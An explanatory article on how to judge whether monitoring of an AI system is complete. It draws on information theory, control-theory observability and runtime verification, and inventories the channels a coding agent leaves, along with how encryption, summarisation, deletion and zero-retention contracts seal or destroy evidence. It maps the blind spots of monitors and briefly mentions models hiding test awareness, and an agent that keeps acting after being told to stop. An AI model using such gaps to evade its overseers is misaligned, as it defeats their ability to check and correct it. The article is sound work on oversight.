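# How to judge whether monitoring of an AI system is complete when channels are sealed or information is lost

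## What a monitor receives from an AI system

Monitoring an AI system means recording some of its inputs, internal activity and outputs, and drawing conclusions from that record. Companies do this to catch misuse, find faults and check whether a system is pursuing a goal other than the task its users gave it. An observer is any person or program that receives some of these records, and a monitor is an observer that raises alarms. Almost no observer receives everything, so monitoring is complete if the observer can work out the rest, or at least the part that matters, from what it does receive.

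### One token through a language model

Most of these systems are built around a large language model, a neural network that continues text. The model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. Given the input "Save the file and close the", the software splits it into tokens and looks up a list of numbers for each one. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer combines a token's numbers with those of the tokens before it and passes new numbers to the next layer. The numbers the network computes in this process are called its activations.

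The last layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. To turn the scores z into probabilities, the software takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the total:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the vocabulary held only "window", "program" and "door", with scores of 3, 2 and 0. Their probabilities would be about 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. The software then chooses one token, either by taking the highest score every time (greedy selection) or by drawing at random according to the probabilities (sampling). If it draws "program", the software adds it to the end of the input, and the network computes scores for the next token. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the text.

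*Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2025) treats a language model's text-generation loop as a dynamical system, meaning that its present state determines its next one. The model's activations contain far more numbers than its text does, and infinitely many activation patterns could have produced the same token. Somebody who sees only the word "program" cannot tell whether the model gave it a probability of 26% or 99%.

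A model's activations are determined by the text and the weights, which are the numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights and the entire input can therefore recompute the activations by running the model again. Liu and colleagues prove that a standard text-only model cannot produce the same visible text through two different internal histories, provided that the observer sees all of the text, including the starting input. Much of the difficulty of monitoring begins when some of that text is hidden.

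### The parts of an agent

An agent is a language model plus software that lets it act on the world. Before the user types anything, the software usually places a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from whoever built the product, at the top of the input. Many current models then write out their working on the way to an answer, in a text called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), long chains of consecutive steps have to pass through this trace, because a single pass through the model's layers allows only a limited number of steps, and results from late layers get back to the first layers through text.

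Tools are programs that the agent can call, such as a web browser or a terminal. In an example from *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers, a user asks about the weather in Paris, and the model writes some reasoning and then a request to a weather tool. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result, "20°C, sunny", to the model's input, and the model then writes its reply. An agent may also have a memory that carries notes from one session to the next. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026) points out that today's systems mostly keep these notes as text, but future ones might store them as lists of numbers that nobody can read directly, or keep changing their weights between sessions. Logs are the surrounding software's records of all this, and they exist only where somebody decided to keep them.

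In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, lists four places where one can monitor an AI system: internal activations, the chain of thought, external actions, and communication between agents. The list omits inputs, presumably because a developer already knows them, but for everyone else the system prompt can be the most important channel.

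### Four observers

A sealed channel carries information that a given observer cannot read, though someone else often can. The most common observers are the user, the outside auditor, the company running the model in a product, and the company holding the weights. The last two may be the same firm. The table shows each observer's usual access when they are separate firms and the product company rents a closed model from its maker.

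| Channel | User | Outside auditor | Company running the model | Company holding the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes, having written it | Yes, as part of the input |
| Raw reasoning trace | Rarely; often a summary | Sometimes | Rarely; often a summary | Yes |
| Tool calls and results | In part | In its own tests | Yes | Whatever passes through the model |
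| Activations | No | Rarely | No | Yes, if it records them |

What users see varies by product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews the public documentation of 30 widely used agents. Ten of them show detailed traces of their actions along with visible reasoning, and six show summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces. Even visible reasoning may not be the original. No setting in Anthropic's interface returns the raw trace of a Claude model. A customer gets either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, which is the default on the newer models. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, its customers can also request a summary and see how many reasoning tokens they paid for, but they cannot see the tokens themselves. In one sample response there, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, so the customer can read only the other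 162.

These limits apply to companies as well as individuals, since a company that builds a product on another company's model is itself a customer. Most of the firms in the index do this, relying on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Staufer and colleagues give the example of HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building business agents on OpenAI's models. They note that HubSpot cannot foresee every use its customers will make of an agent, and that those customers cannot inspect the behaviour of the underlying model. The limits differ for open-weight models, which anybody can download. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, a guide to running its own open model, explains how developers can process the raw trace, which its hosted models do not offer.

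What an auditor can see depends on the access the developer grants. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and read outputs, sometimes with the reasoning trace. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as some activations or next-token probabilities. White-box access gives full access to the model, including the ability to train it further. Outside evaluators often get only black-box access, and only briefly. UK AISI and Apollo Research, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo Research argues that auditors need white-box access because a model may detect that it is being tested without mentioning this in its reasoning trace. Developers have reasons to limit access. For instance, next-token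 probabilities can let an outsider work out a model's size and architecture. Charnock and colleagues think technical and legal safeguards can probably contain such risks.

The company holding the weights can see the most, but only from the records it chooses to keep. OpenAI described its monitor for internal coding agents in March 2026, and *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk* (miclchen) summarises the design. A language model reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end, reading every chain of thought, message, tool call and tool output. The monitor covers about 99.9% of internal coding traffic. This is very high coverage (the share of channels, runs or actions that monitoring examines), but the figure applies only to traffic, and everything the monitor reads is text.

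When reasoning is encrypted, how complete a trace is depends on who is observing it. Anthropic sends the customer a summary of the model's reasoning or an empty field, along with an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The customer has to return that copy unchanged when continuing the conversation with a tool result, and Anthropic's server then decrypts it. The customer therefore has the complete trace on its own machine but cannot read it.

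### A secret instruction

Indistinguishable states are different internal states that give an observer exactly the same record. Suppose a company offers a general assistant and adds a line to the system prompt telling it to recommend a certain partner firm whenever somebody asks about travel insurance. A user who has never seen this line asks for help with a spreadsheet formula, and the assistant gives the same answer, word for word, that it would have given without the line. The extra line changes the model's activations, but the user's record is the same in both cases.

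Small experiments suggest that different hidden prompts can readily produce the same output. Liu and colleagues ran two older models, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B, with 100 different hidden prompts of a single token each. Even after 100 tokens of output, roughly a third of the hidden prompts could share identical text on GPT-2, and about a fifth could on LLaMA-2-7B. A one-token prompt influences output much less than a paragraph of instructions does, so these figures are weak evidence about a modern assistant, but they show that a long output need not reveal a hidden input. Liu and colleagues also constructed hidden prompts for both models that kept the output ordinary for a while and then changed it.

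The question is when an observer has enough information in its own record to work out what the sealed channels contain.

### Measuring what stays unknown

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s, puts a number on what an observer does not know. The entropy of an unknown quantity X is the average amount of information, in bits, needed to settle its value:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

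A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, since an observer who bets on heads is rarely wrong. A fair die has log₂ 6 bits, or about 2.58.

Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once the observer has learned something else, Y:

H(X|Y) = −Σ p(x,y) log₂ p(x|y)

Imagine that someone rolls the die out of sight and reports only whether the number is odd or even. Three equally likely faces remain, so the conditional entropy is log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. Mutual information is the amount by which the report has reduced the uncertainty:

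I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

For the die and the report of odd or even, it is exactly 1 bit.

The secret instruction can be analyzed in the same way as the coin. Let X be whether the line about travel insurance is present. If the user considers both answers equally likely, the entropy of X is 1 bit. The spreadsheet conversation reads the same either way, so its mutual information with X is zero. A conversation about insurance could provide the full bit, if the model always names the partner when the line is present and never names it otherwise. If one conversation in a hundred is about insurance, a conversation picked at random yields 0.01 bits on average. That average combines ninety-nine records that provide no information about X with one that determines it, which is a reason to be careful with averages when the aim is to miss nothing.

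Whether monitoring is complete also depends on X, the information the observer wants to recover. An engineer tracing a fault may want the whole internal state, including the activations. A user who suspects a secret instruction may want the hidden input, meaning the wording of that instruction. A regulator may need to know only whether any instruction favours the partner firm. An observer who cannot recover the whole internal state may still be able to answer the regulator's question.

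Suppose a monitor needs to know only whether the die landed on six. A report of "odd" or "even" carries 1 bit about the roll, but it leaves the question open when the roll is even, which is half the time. A report of "six" or "not six" carries only about 0.65 bits, yet it always settles the question. More information about the state therefore doesn't always make monitoring better, and nobody can check a claim that monitoring is complete unless it specifies the target.

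### Why the question is current

The Alignment Project's *Information Theory and Cryptography*, a research agenda hosted by UK AISI, seeks proofs of the limits on what AI systems can hide, reveal or prove about their behaviour. Its tools include entropy, channel capacity (the most information that a channel can carry) and cryptographic hardness (the difficulty of breaking a code with realistic computing power). Its open problems include how much a model could conceal in ordinary-looking text, and whether anyone can detect a backdoor (a change that makes a model behave differently on one particular trigger) before the trigger appears. The agenda calls for impossibility results as well as working protocols, so that researchers don't spend years on methods that cannot succeed. The Alignment Project, an international fund launched in 2025, awarded more than £27 million to over 60 AI alignment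 projects in its first round.

Much of what monitors read today is available only because current models happen to reason and keep their memories in text, so changes in the models could remove it. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor and co-authors at UK AISI, draws on interviews with 25 experts and identifies more than twenty ways in which current oversight could degrade. The experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning, which is multi-step computation carried in activations and never written as text, will replace written reasoning. If it does, even the company holding the weights will lose the readable trace.

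## Deciding what the monitor must recover

A claim that monitoring is complete is meaningless unless it specifies what the monitor must recover, so anyone judging a monitoring arrangement has to choose this target first. Some targets require more information in the record than others.

### From the exact state to a single property

The most demanding target is the exact internal state, meaning everything inside the system that can affect what it does next. An engineer tracing a fault tries to recover this state.

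A weaker target is to recover the state except for differences that never affect behaviour. If a program stores two numbers and only ever uses their sum, it behaves the same with 2 and 3 as with 1 and 4, and an observer who knows the sum is 5 can predict everything the program will do. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to text, treating two inputs as having the same meaning if the model would continue them in the same way.

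"Never" has to cover every input the system might still receive. The assistant with the secret line about travel insurance answers a spreadsheet question just as an ordinary assistant would, but it answers differently when somebody asks about insurance, so an observer with this target still has to find out whether the line is there. Behaviour also has to include actions the observer does not record, such as messages an agent sends over an unwatched connection.

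The least demanding target is usually a single property, such as whether any instruction favours the partner firm. In control engineering, a target is functionally observable if the outputs determine its value. *On Functional Observability of Nonlinear Systems and the Design of Functional Observers* (2025) states this condition as a requirement that two different values of the target can never produce the same output signal. The outputs may determine one property while revealing little else about the system. A single property is not always the least demanding target, because it can concern details that never affect behaviour. For example, knowing that two numbers add up to 5 does not tell us whether the first is even.

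### Kalman's rank test

In 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman introduced the idea of observability, which comes with an exact test for linear systems. In a linear system, each variable at the next step is a weighted sum of the variables now. Let x be the list of internal variables and y the observer's reading. A matrix A holds the weights, and a matrix C picks out what the observer measures:

x(t+1) = A x(t)

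y(t) = C x(t)

A system is observable if its inputs and outputs determine its starting state uniquely. This system has no inputs, so the readings alone must determine the state. The first reading is C x(0), the second is CA x(0), the third is CA² x(0), and so on. The test stacks the matrices C, CA, CA² and so on into one matrix and finds its rank, which is the number of rows left after discarding any that are combinations of the others. A system with n variables is observable exactly when the rank is n. The stack can stop at CAⁿ⁻¹, because all later rows are combinations of the earlier ones.

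Suppose there are two variables and the observer measures only the first, so that C = [1, 0]. Let each variable shrink on its own:

A = [[0.5, 0], [0, 0.8]]

Then CA = [0.5, 0], which is half of C, so the matrix [C; CA] has rank 1. The readings are 4, 2, 1 and so on whether the system starts at (4, 10) or (4, 0). More readings do not help, because the second variable never influences the first.

Now let the second variable feed the first:

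A = [[0.5, 1], [0, 0.8]]

This time CA = [0.5, 1], and the rank is 2. Starting from (4, 10), the first variable becomes 0.5 × 4 + 10 = 12. An observer who reads 4 and then 12 can subtract half of 4 from 12 to recover the hidden 10. Both systems have the same sensor and a sealed second variable, but in this one the sealed variable affects the first variable, which the observer can see. Counting sealed channels is therefore a poor way to judge whether monitoring is complete.

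The same algebra works for a narrower target. *On the Popov-Belevitch-Hautus tests for functional observability and output controllability* (2024) considers a target z = F x, where F picks out the combination of variables that the observer cares about. The system is functionally observable if inputs and outputs over some finite time determine the starting value of z, whatever the starting state. This holds if adding F to the stack as an extra row leaves the rank unchanged. In the uncoupled system, the observer can recover the first variable alone, because F = [1, 0] leaves the rank at 1, but not the sum of the two variables, because F = [1, 1] raises it to 2. *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks* (2022) shows that functional observability is necessary and sufficient for recovering such a target, so no other method can recover a target that fails the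 test.

Sometimes an estimate that improves with time is good enough. In the uncoupled system, the hidden second variable loses a fifth of its value at every step, so only about 1% remains after 20 steps. An observer who guesses zero will soon be nearly right about the current value, though the starting value stays unknown. If the multiplier were 1.1 instead of 0.8, the variable would grow to almost seven times its original size over those 20 steps, and the guess would be useless. *Nonlinear Functional Estimation* (2023) gives the general condition for linear systems, called functional detectability, which requires every part of the system to decay to zero, be observable, or have no effect on the target.

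All of this assumes that the observer knows the inputs. *Strong Functional Observability and Strong Functional Detectability* (2026) points out that unknown inputs can move the internal state while the measured outputs stay at zero. Suppose the coupled system starts at (0, 10) and somebody secretly adds −10 to the first variable at the first step, −8 at the next and −6.4 after that. Each addition cancels what the second variable contributes, so the observer reads zero every time, just as if both variables were zero. The system passes the rank test, but the observer learns nothing about the second variable. Text that reaches an AI agent through a sealed channel is also an unknown input, so a result that holds when every input channel is open may fail once one is sealed.

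This test does not apply directly to neural networks because they are not linear. The definition of observability and the method of looking for two starting states with the same outputs still apply.

### Knowing the present without the past

A system is reconstructible if its past inputs and outputs determine its current state, even if they don't determine its starting state. The simplest example is a system that resets to zero, where every entry of A is 0. With only the first variable measured, the rank is 1, and the observer never learns where the second variable started. After one step, though, the observer knows without a reading that both variables are zero. Similarly, if an agent wipes its notes at the end of each session, the observer knows afterwards that the notes are empty, but not what they contained.

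In a system without randomness, observability implies reconstructibility, because an observer who knows the starting state and the inputs can calculate everything that follows. Reconstructibility also implies observability if every step is reversible, because the observer can then calculate backwards from the present state.

Irreversible loss inside a system therefore harms knowledge of the past first. When two different states lead to the same next state, an observer no longer has to tell them apart to know the present, but the evidence of which one occurred may be gone. The language-model result of Liu and colleagues is an example. Once a model that chooses its tokens without randomness has written enough to fill its context window (the stretch of text it can read at once), the output determines the window's contents, but a hidden starting text may stay unknown.

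Many of the questions that monitoring is meant to answer are about the past. An auditor may be able to establish that an agent holds no copy of a password now, but not whether it held one an hour ago, unless something recorded it at the time. Deleting an outside log can be worse than a loss inside the system, because it removes evidence about the past and, if the agent still remembers what the log recorded, may also leave the observer unsure of the agent's present state.

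### What a finite record can settle

Runtime verification is the study of programs that check other programs as they run. Its researchers ask what a monitor can conclude from the record so far and judge monitors by two standards. A sound monitor raises no false alarms, and a complete one misses no violations. Either standard is easy to meet alone, because a monitor that never raises an alarm is sound and one that raises an alarm at every step is complete.

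*An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) extends these definitions to monitors that can confirm a property as well as reject it. In the paper, a sound monitor confirms a property only if the run satisfies it and rejects it only if the run violates it. A complete monitor reaches a verdict on every run, and no verdict can be withdrawn later.

A finite record can refute a property of the form "the agent never does X" but cannot confirm it. For example, a recorded deletion permanently refutes "the agent never deletes the backups", but a million steps without a deletion do not confirm it, because the agent could delete the backups at the next step. A finite record can confirm "the agent eventually files its report" but cannot refute it, because the agent may still file the report later. *Monitoring Data Minimisation* (2018) gives the example "Every request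 is acknowledged", which a finite record can neither confirm nor refute, because a late acknowledgement may still arrive and so may a new request.

*The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) calls a record definitive if every possible continuation gives the same answer. Until then, an accurate monitor has to report "unknown". A dashboard that shows only alarms can hide this verdict, because "unknown" and "confirmed safe" look the same on it.

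Aceto and colleagues prove that almost no property has a monitor that is complete in both directions, detecting every run that satisfies the property and every run that violates it, if runs may either stop or go on forever and the monitor cannot tell that a run has stopped. A run might stop before doing anything, so a complete monitor must give a verdict before the first event. It cannot withdraw that verdict, so it gives the same one for every run. The verdict is always right only if all runs satisfy the property or none does.

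The result depends heavily on its assumptions. *Adventures in Monitorability* (2019) constructs sound and complete monitors for properties of never-ending runs that depend on a limited number of opening steps, such as whether the agent asks for permission within its first ten actions. Aceto and colleagues also note that every property becomes monitorable if runs are finite and the monitor can see them end. This helps with AI agents, whose sessions usually end. A full record of a closed session can confirm that the agent deleted no backups during that session, but not that it will never delete any.

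Knowledge of the system can also help an observer confirm that something will never happen. *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes by Bollig (2026), describes a system in which exactly one of two events occurs, either an error or a signal that rules out any later error. An observer who knows this and sees the signal can confirm that no error ever occurs. Similarly, if the surrounding software permanently removes an agent's access to the backups, and the agent has no other route to them, a record of the removal can confirm that the agent will not reach them afterwards. How reliable this conclusion is depends on the observer's grounds for believing that no other route exists.

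A monitor may never reach a verdict on a property, even if the property is "monitorable". Under a common reading of a definition by the computer scientists Pnueli and Zaks, a property is monitorable if every record could continue in a way that would settle whether the property holds. "Failure never occurs and success is eventually reached" qualifies, because a failure at any point would refute it. But if success is reached and no failure ever occurs, the monitor will output "unknown" forever. Aceto and colleagues found that published definitions differ on cases like this one, and that some frequently cited definitions contain serious errors.

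### When the observer misses some events

The monitor discussed so far sees every event up to the present, but sealed channels hide some of those events. In Bollig's account, an observer knows a fact if it is true in every possible run that matches the record so far. He illustrates this with systems that send out a steady signal and may suffer an error that the observer cannot see directly.

| What the observer sees if an error occurs | Can the observer detect it? |
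|---|---|
| The signal changes for good two steps later | Yes, within two steps |
| The signal carries on unchanged | No |
| The signal is blank for one step, at the moment of the error | Yes, immediately |
| The signal changes eventually, after any number of steps | Yes, but with no deadline |

The observer can detect the blank step only by counting steps. If the log keeps only the steps where something was visible, the record looks normal. Whether monitoring is complete can therefore depend on timestamps, even if they don't show what the system did. The slow change in the last row matters because a monitor that eventually catches every error may still catch some only after they have caused damage.

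Bollig proves that a monitor can catch every error within a fixed number of steps, without false alarms, if and only if no run with an error has the same record as an error-free run until that many steps after the error. A computer can search efficiently for a pair of runs that match in this way if the system has a modest number of states. An AI agent has far too many states for an exhaustive search, but a single pair is enough to disprove a claim of completeness.

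A monitor's verdicts can still be correct when it has only partial information. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) gives two results showing that verdicts from such a monitor also hold for one with full information. However, a monitor with partial information has to return "unknown" more often.

### The rule on indistinguishable states

An observer can monitor a property completely only if the property has the same value in any two states that the observer cannot tell apart. Suppose two states produce the same record, but the agent has broken a rule in only one of them. The monitor has to respond the same way in both, so it either raises a false alarm in the innocent state or misses the violation in the other. Deciding partly at random does not help, because the chance of an alarm is still the same in both states.

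*Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (2016) proves a general principle that leads to the same conclusion. If an agent may act only when some fact holds, it must know that fact when it acts. The paper's example is a cash machine that pays out only to customers with good credit, so it must know that a customer's credit is good before paying. Likewise, a monitor that never gives false alarms must know that a violation has happened before it raises an alarm, and it cannot know this if an innocent state fits the record equally well.

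Meeting the condition guarantees only that a correct verdict exists for each record. Finding that verdict may take more computing power than anyone has. For instance, an encrypted reasoning trace may determine the verdict and still be unreadable in practice.

Damaged records make more states indistinguishable. If a log may have lost entries, the observer has to consider every state whose original record could have become the one they have. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) calls a property immune to a given kind of corruption if the monitor reaches the same verdict on the original record and the corrupted one.

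A record in effect sorts the possible states into groups, and the rule requires the property to be constant within each group. If it isn't, the observer can either split the group with more information or choose a narrower property. After the spreadsheet conversation, the user cannot tell whether the secret line about travel insurance is present. The user can answer a narrower question by reading the conversation, which is whether the assistant has named the partner firm in it. Seeing the system prompt would settle the broader question, and further runs might too. *If At First You Don't Succeed* (2023) extends what a monitor can check by accumulating records over repeated executions. The user could start a new conversation and ask about insurance. If the line always makes the assistant name the firm, an answer that leaves the firm out would show that the line is absent.

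## Marking which channels are sealed and where information is destroyed

After choosing a target, an observer should list every channel that could carry evidence about it. Where the observer's record has a gap, the information either still exists somewhere the observer cannot read or no longer exists anywhere. Someone with the right access can open a sealed channel, even months later, but if an irreversible step has destroyed the information, only a record made beforehand can help.

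### An inventory for one coding agent

Suppose a software company builds a coding agent on Claude Fable 5.1, a model it rents from Anthropic, and leaves the retention settings at their defaults. The agent reads the company's source code, runs commands on the company's own machines and keeps notes in files there. The table draws on Anthropic's *API and data retention* and *Covered Models*, a list of the models Anthropic considers capable enough to need extra safeguards.

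| Channel | Who can read it | How long it lasts | What can destroy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, including files the agent reads | User, company, Anthropic | At least 30 days at Anthropic; the company sets its own limit | Replacing a long session with a summary and deleting the original |
| System prompt | Company, Anthropic | Same as the prompt | Writing a new version without saving the old one |
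| Reasoning trace | Anthropic; the company can get a summary | The encrypted copy lasts as long as the company keeps it | Deleting the last copy |
| Activations | Anthropic, if it records them | Usually a fraction of a second; longer in a cache | The next computation, or the cache's expiry |
| Tool calls and results | Company; Anthropic sees what passes through the model | As long as the logs that hold them | Trimming old results from the input and keeping no log |
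| Memory | Company; Anthropic sees any notes the agent loads | Until someone changes the files | The agent overwriting its own notes |
| Network traffic | Company, if it records it; outside servers see what reaches them | Gone once sent, unless someone records it | Failing to record it |
| Logs | Whoever keeps them | Until the keeper's time limit | Expiry, deletion or editing |

The same piece of information can appear in several rows. If the agent opens a settings file that contains a password, the password enters the prompt and may then appear in the reasoning trace, a command and a request to an outside server. An auditor can confirm that the agent held the password from a single surviving copy, but needs a record of every channel through which it could have arrived to rule that out.

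Anthropic can't see much of what the tool calls do, because the company's machine runs the commands and Anthropic receives only the text of each command and whatever text the company's software sends back. If the agent runs a script that prints only "done", Anthropic has no record of what else the script did. The company can record this itself, provided it has found every way out of the machine, including any missing from its list.

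Some activations last longer than a single computation. When several requests begin with the same text, the server can save certain activations for that text, called the key-value cache, so the model doesn't have to process the text again. Anthropic holds this cache in memory and deletes it promptly after it expires. OpenAI may keep an encrypted version for up to 24 hours on the machine that ran the model. An investigator who wants activations from last week has to recompute them from a stored input.

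Retention also varies between products from the same firm. If a customer runs code in a container (an isolated workspace) on Anthropic's servers, Anthropic may keep the container's data for up to 30 days. It deletes message threads, a feature that holds a conversation on the server, within an hour of their last use. Transcripts from its hosted agents last until the customer deletes them. The records of local sessions of Claude Code, its coding tool, that organisations obtain through its compliance interface can last six years by default. An inventory therefore has to describe one particular configuration and include the outside services the agent calls, which keep data under their own policies.

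### Steps that merge different inputs

A many-to-one step turns several different inputs into the same output. The standard example is an AND gate, a basic part of digital circuits that takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. An observer who sees a 1 knows both inputs, but a 0 leaves three possibilities: 00, 01 and 10. If all four input pairs are equally likely, a 0 appears three times in four, and the average uncertainty about the inputs is:

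H(inputs | output) = ¾ × log₂ 3 + ¼ × 0 ≈ 1.19 bits

The inputs had 2 bits of entropy, so the gate loses more than half of it, but an observer who only wants to know whether both inputs were 1 loses nothing.

A language model contains many steps of this kind. Even turning scores into probabilities is many-to-one, because adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, scores of 3, 2 and 0 give the same probabilities as 13, 12 and 10. This loss doesn't matter for predicting behaviour. Choosing a token loses far more information, because the chosen token does not show how close the other candidates came.

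Rounding merges numbers that are close together. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format for neural networks, the next number after 1 is 1.0078125, so 1.001 and 1.003 both become 1. If the observer stores numbers at lower precision than the model used, the stored copy may lose a difference that affected a later step.

Summarising is probably the most important case for a coding agent. When a session grows too long for the model's input, the software may replace the earlier part with a summary, which developers call compaction. There are far fewer possible short texts than long ones, so many different transcripts must share a summary. Suppose the user wrote "don't touch the customer database" early in the session and the summary leaves this out. The agent continues without the instruction. An observer who has kept only the summary knows what text the agent is working from now, but cannot tell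 that the user ever gave the instruction, and so cannot judge whether the agent is disobeying it.

### Undoing a step by keeping its history

The physicist Rolf Landauer studied these steps in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961). He called an operation logically irreversible if its output does not determine its inputs, and argued that erasing one bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Real chips release far more for other reasons, so measuring their heat is not a practical way to recover what they erased.

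Charles Bennett showed in *Logical Reversibility of Computation* (1973) that a computer can avoid irreversible steps. His machine records enough information at each step to undo it. When it reaches the answer, it copies it to separate storage, then runs backwards, clearing the history. It finishes with only the original input and the answer.

A full log, like Bennett's history, keeps the information needed to undo each step. To undo an AND gate, the log must record which of the three possible input pairs occurred when the output was 0, but it needs to record nothing when the output was 1. This takes at least 1.19 bits on average, the same amount the gate loses. To undo a token choice, the log must hold the scores or everything needed to recompute them by rerunning the model. A log that holds only the agent's messages and commands is not enough to undo the choice.

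Bennett's machine can clear its history safely because it keeps its input and can repeat the computation. An agent's session may depend on web pages that have since changed, or on files the agent has overwritten. The log therefore has to include those inputs and be stored where the agent cannot edit it.

### Deleting the only copy

A deletion is irreversible only if no other copy exists. Suppose the software company deletes its transcript of a session after 14 days, and Anthropic deletes its own after 30. On day 20 the company can no longer read the session, but Anthropic can. After day 30 the session is gone unless someone has made another copy. An inventory should therefore give the date when the last copy will be deleted, because investigators who start later won't be able to read the session.

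Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from its Covered Models for longer than 30 days if a safety investigation or the law requires it, and it may keep flagged sessions for up to two years. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and longer if needed to meet legal duties or protect people from harm. These exceptions help most when somebody has already noticed a problem. If no automated system flagged a violation, the company will usually delete the records of it on schedule.

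Deleting a decryption key can destroy as much information as deleting the data. If only one key opens an archive and that key is erased, every encrypted copy becomes unreadable. This is a convenient way to delete data from backups, but a company can also be left with a complete archive and no usable evidence.

Claims of deletion are hard to check. An auditor can confirm that a file is missing from one server, but that doesn't prove that nobody has another copy. The auditor shouldn't treat evidence as destroyed just because the company says it was deleted.

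### One-way functions

A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The most familiar examples are cryptographic hashes, which turn a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. Changing a single letter of the text produces a completely different string. The hash of a system prompt usually determines the prompt in principle, since only one plausible text will match it. But recovering the text would require trying candidates one at a time, and a page of unknown instructions has far too many candidates to try.

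Entropy does not measure how hard it is to recover a prompt from its hash. If only one plausible text fits the hash, the conditional entropy of the prompt is close to zero, even though nobody can work out what the prompt was. The protection also depends on the number of candidates. A hash of a six-digit code offers almost no protection, because an ordinary computer can try all one million codes very quickly.

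A monitor can still use a hash to confirm a guess. One of Anthropic's caching features briefly stores hashes and estimated token counts to compare one request with the next without storing the prompts. An auditor could use the same method to check whether a system prompt has changed. The company would publish a hash of the prompt today, and if it later disclosed the text, the auditor could hash that text and compare the hashes.

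Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would settle whether P equals NP. A judgment that nobody can recover a text from its hash is therefore based on the methods known today, and a better method could overturn it. But no future method could recover the inputs of an AND gate from an output of 0 alone, because three different pairs of inputs produce it.

Encryption resembles a one-way function for anyone without the key, so an observer who has an encrypted trace should mark the channel as sealed and note who can open it.

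### Reasoning that customers store but cannot read

AI companies seal some channels on purpose. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna describes looking for the model's reasoning in session logs that Claude Code had saved on a local disk. The log held an encrypted string of 600 characters and no text. OpenAI also returns an encrypted copy of a model's reasoning if the customer requests one.

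A different model writes the summaries that Anthropic offers, and the model doing the reasoning never receives them, so they are a separate channel with its own many-to-one step. Some newer Claude models also write short progress notes between tool calls for the person watching. When summaries are on, a customer cannot tell a summary of one of these notes from a summary of the reasoning. Asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer may not work, since several recent models can refuse such requests.

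The encryption also protects the record from changes. When a customer returns an encrypted block, Anthropic's server verifies that Claude produced it. On recent models, the server also checks whether the customer has changed the system prompt, the tools or any message before the block, and may reject the request if so. So a customer can't easily give the model false reasoning or move real reasoning into another conversation.

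Changing models mid-task can remove reasoning from the agent's state. Claude Opus 5.5 cannot read Claude Fable 5.1's encrypted reasoning, so if the software switches from Fable to Opus, Anthropic's server drops that reasoning. The company still has its encrypted copy, so nothing has been destroyed, but Opus continues the task without access to the reasoning behind Fable's decisions. A log that omits the switch would mislead anyone trying to establish what information the agent had.

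### Contracts that leave the provider without a record

Under a zero-retention contract, the model's provider does not store prompts or answers after returning a response. Hospitals, banks and law firms ask for these contracts because they handle confidential data. The customer can still keep its own records, so the information may survive even though an auditor can't get it from the provider. If the customer keeps no log either, the information is lost.

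Zero retention has exceptions. OpenAI still keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and some features store data even when zero retention is on. Anthropic's zero-retention contracts do not cover the outside services that an agent uses, and they cover Anthropic's hosted agents only when the customer stores the transcripts. An auditor therefore has to check the features in use as well as the contract.

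These contracts make some misuse hard to detect. A provider can examine each request as it arrives, but a group may split a cyberattack into dozens of ordinary-looking requests and send them from several accounts. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) gives similar examples, including an agent that continues to act after someone tells it to stop. OpenAI's existing safety systems for zero-retention customers judged each interaction separately, so they could miss a violation that is visible only across several.

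Anthropic initially responded to this problem by requiring customers to accept 30 days of data retention when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft and others restricted their use of the models as a result. Anthropic said that some of the misuse it had seen involved stolen customer credentials, which it found hard to detect without monitoring traffic. When it launched Claude Fable 5.1, it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will keep the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls. The article's headline is overstated, because Anthropic still lists 30 days as the default for these models, with a temporary zero-retention option for eligible customers until the new system is ready.

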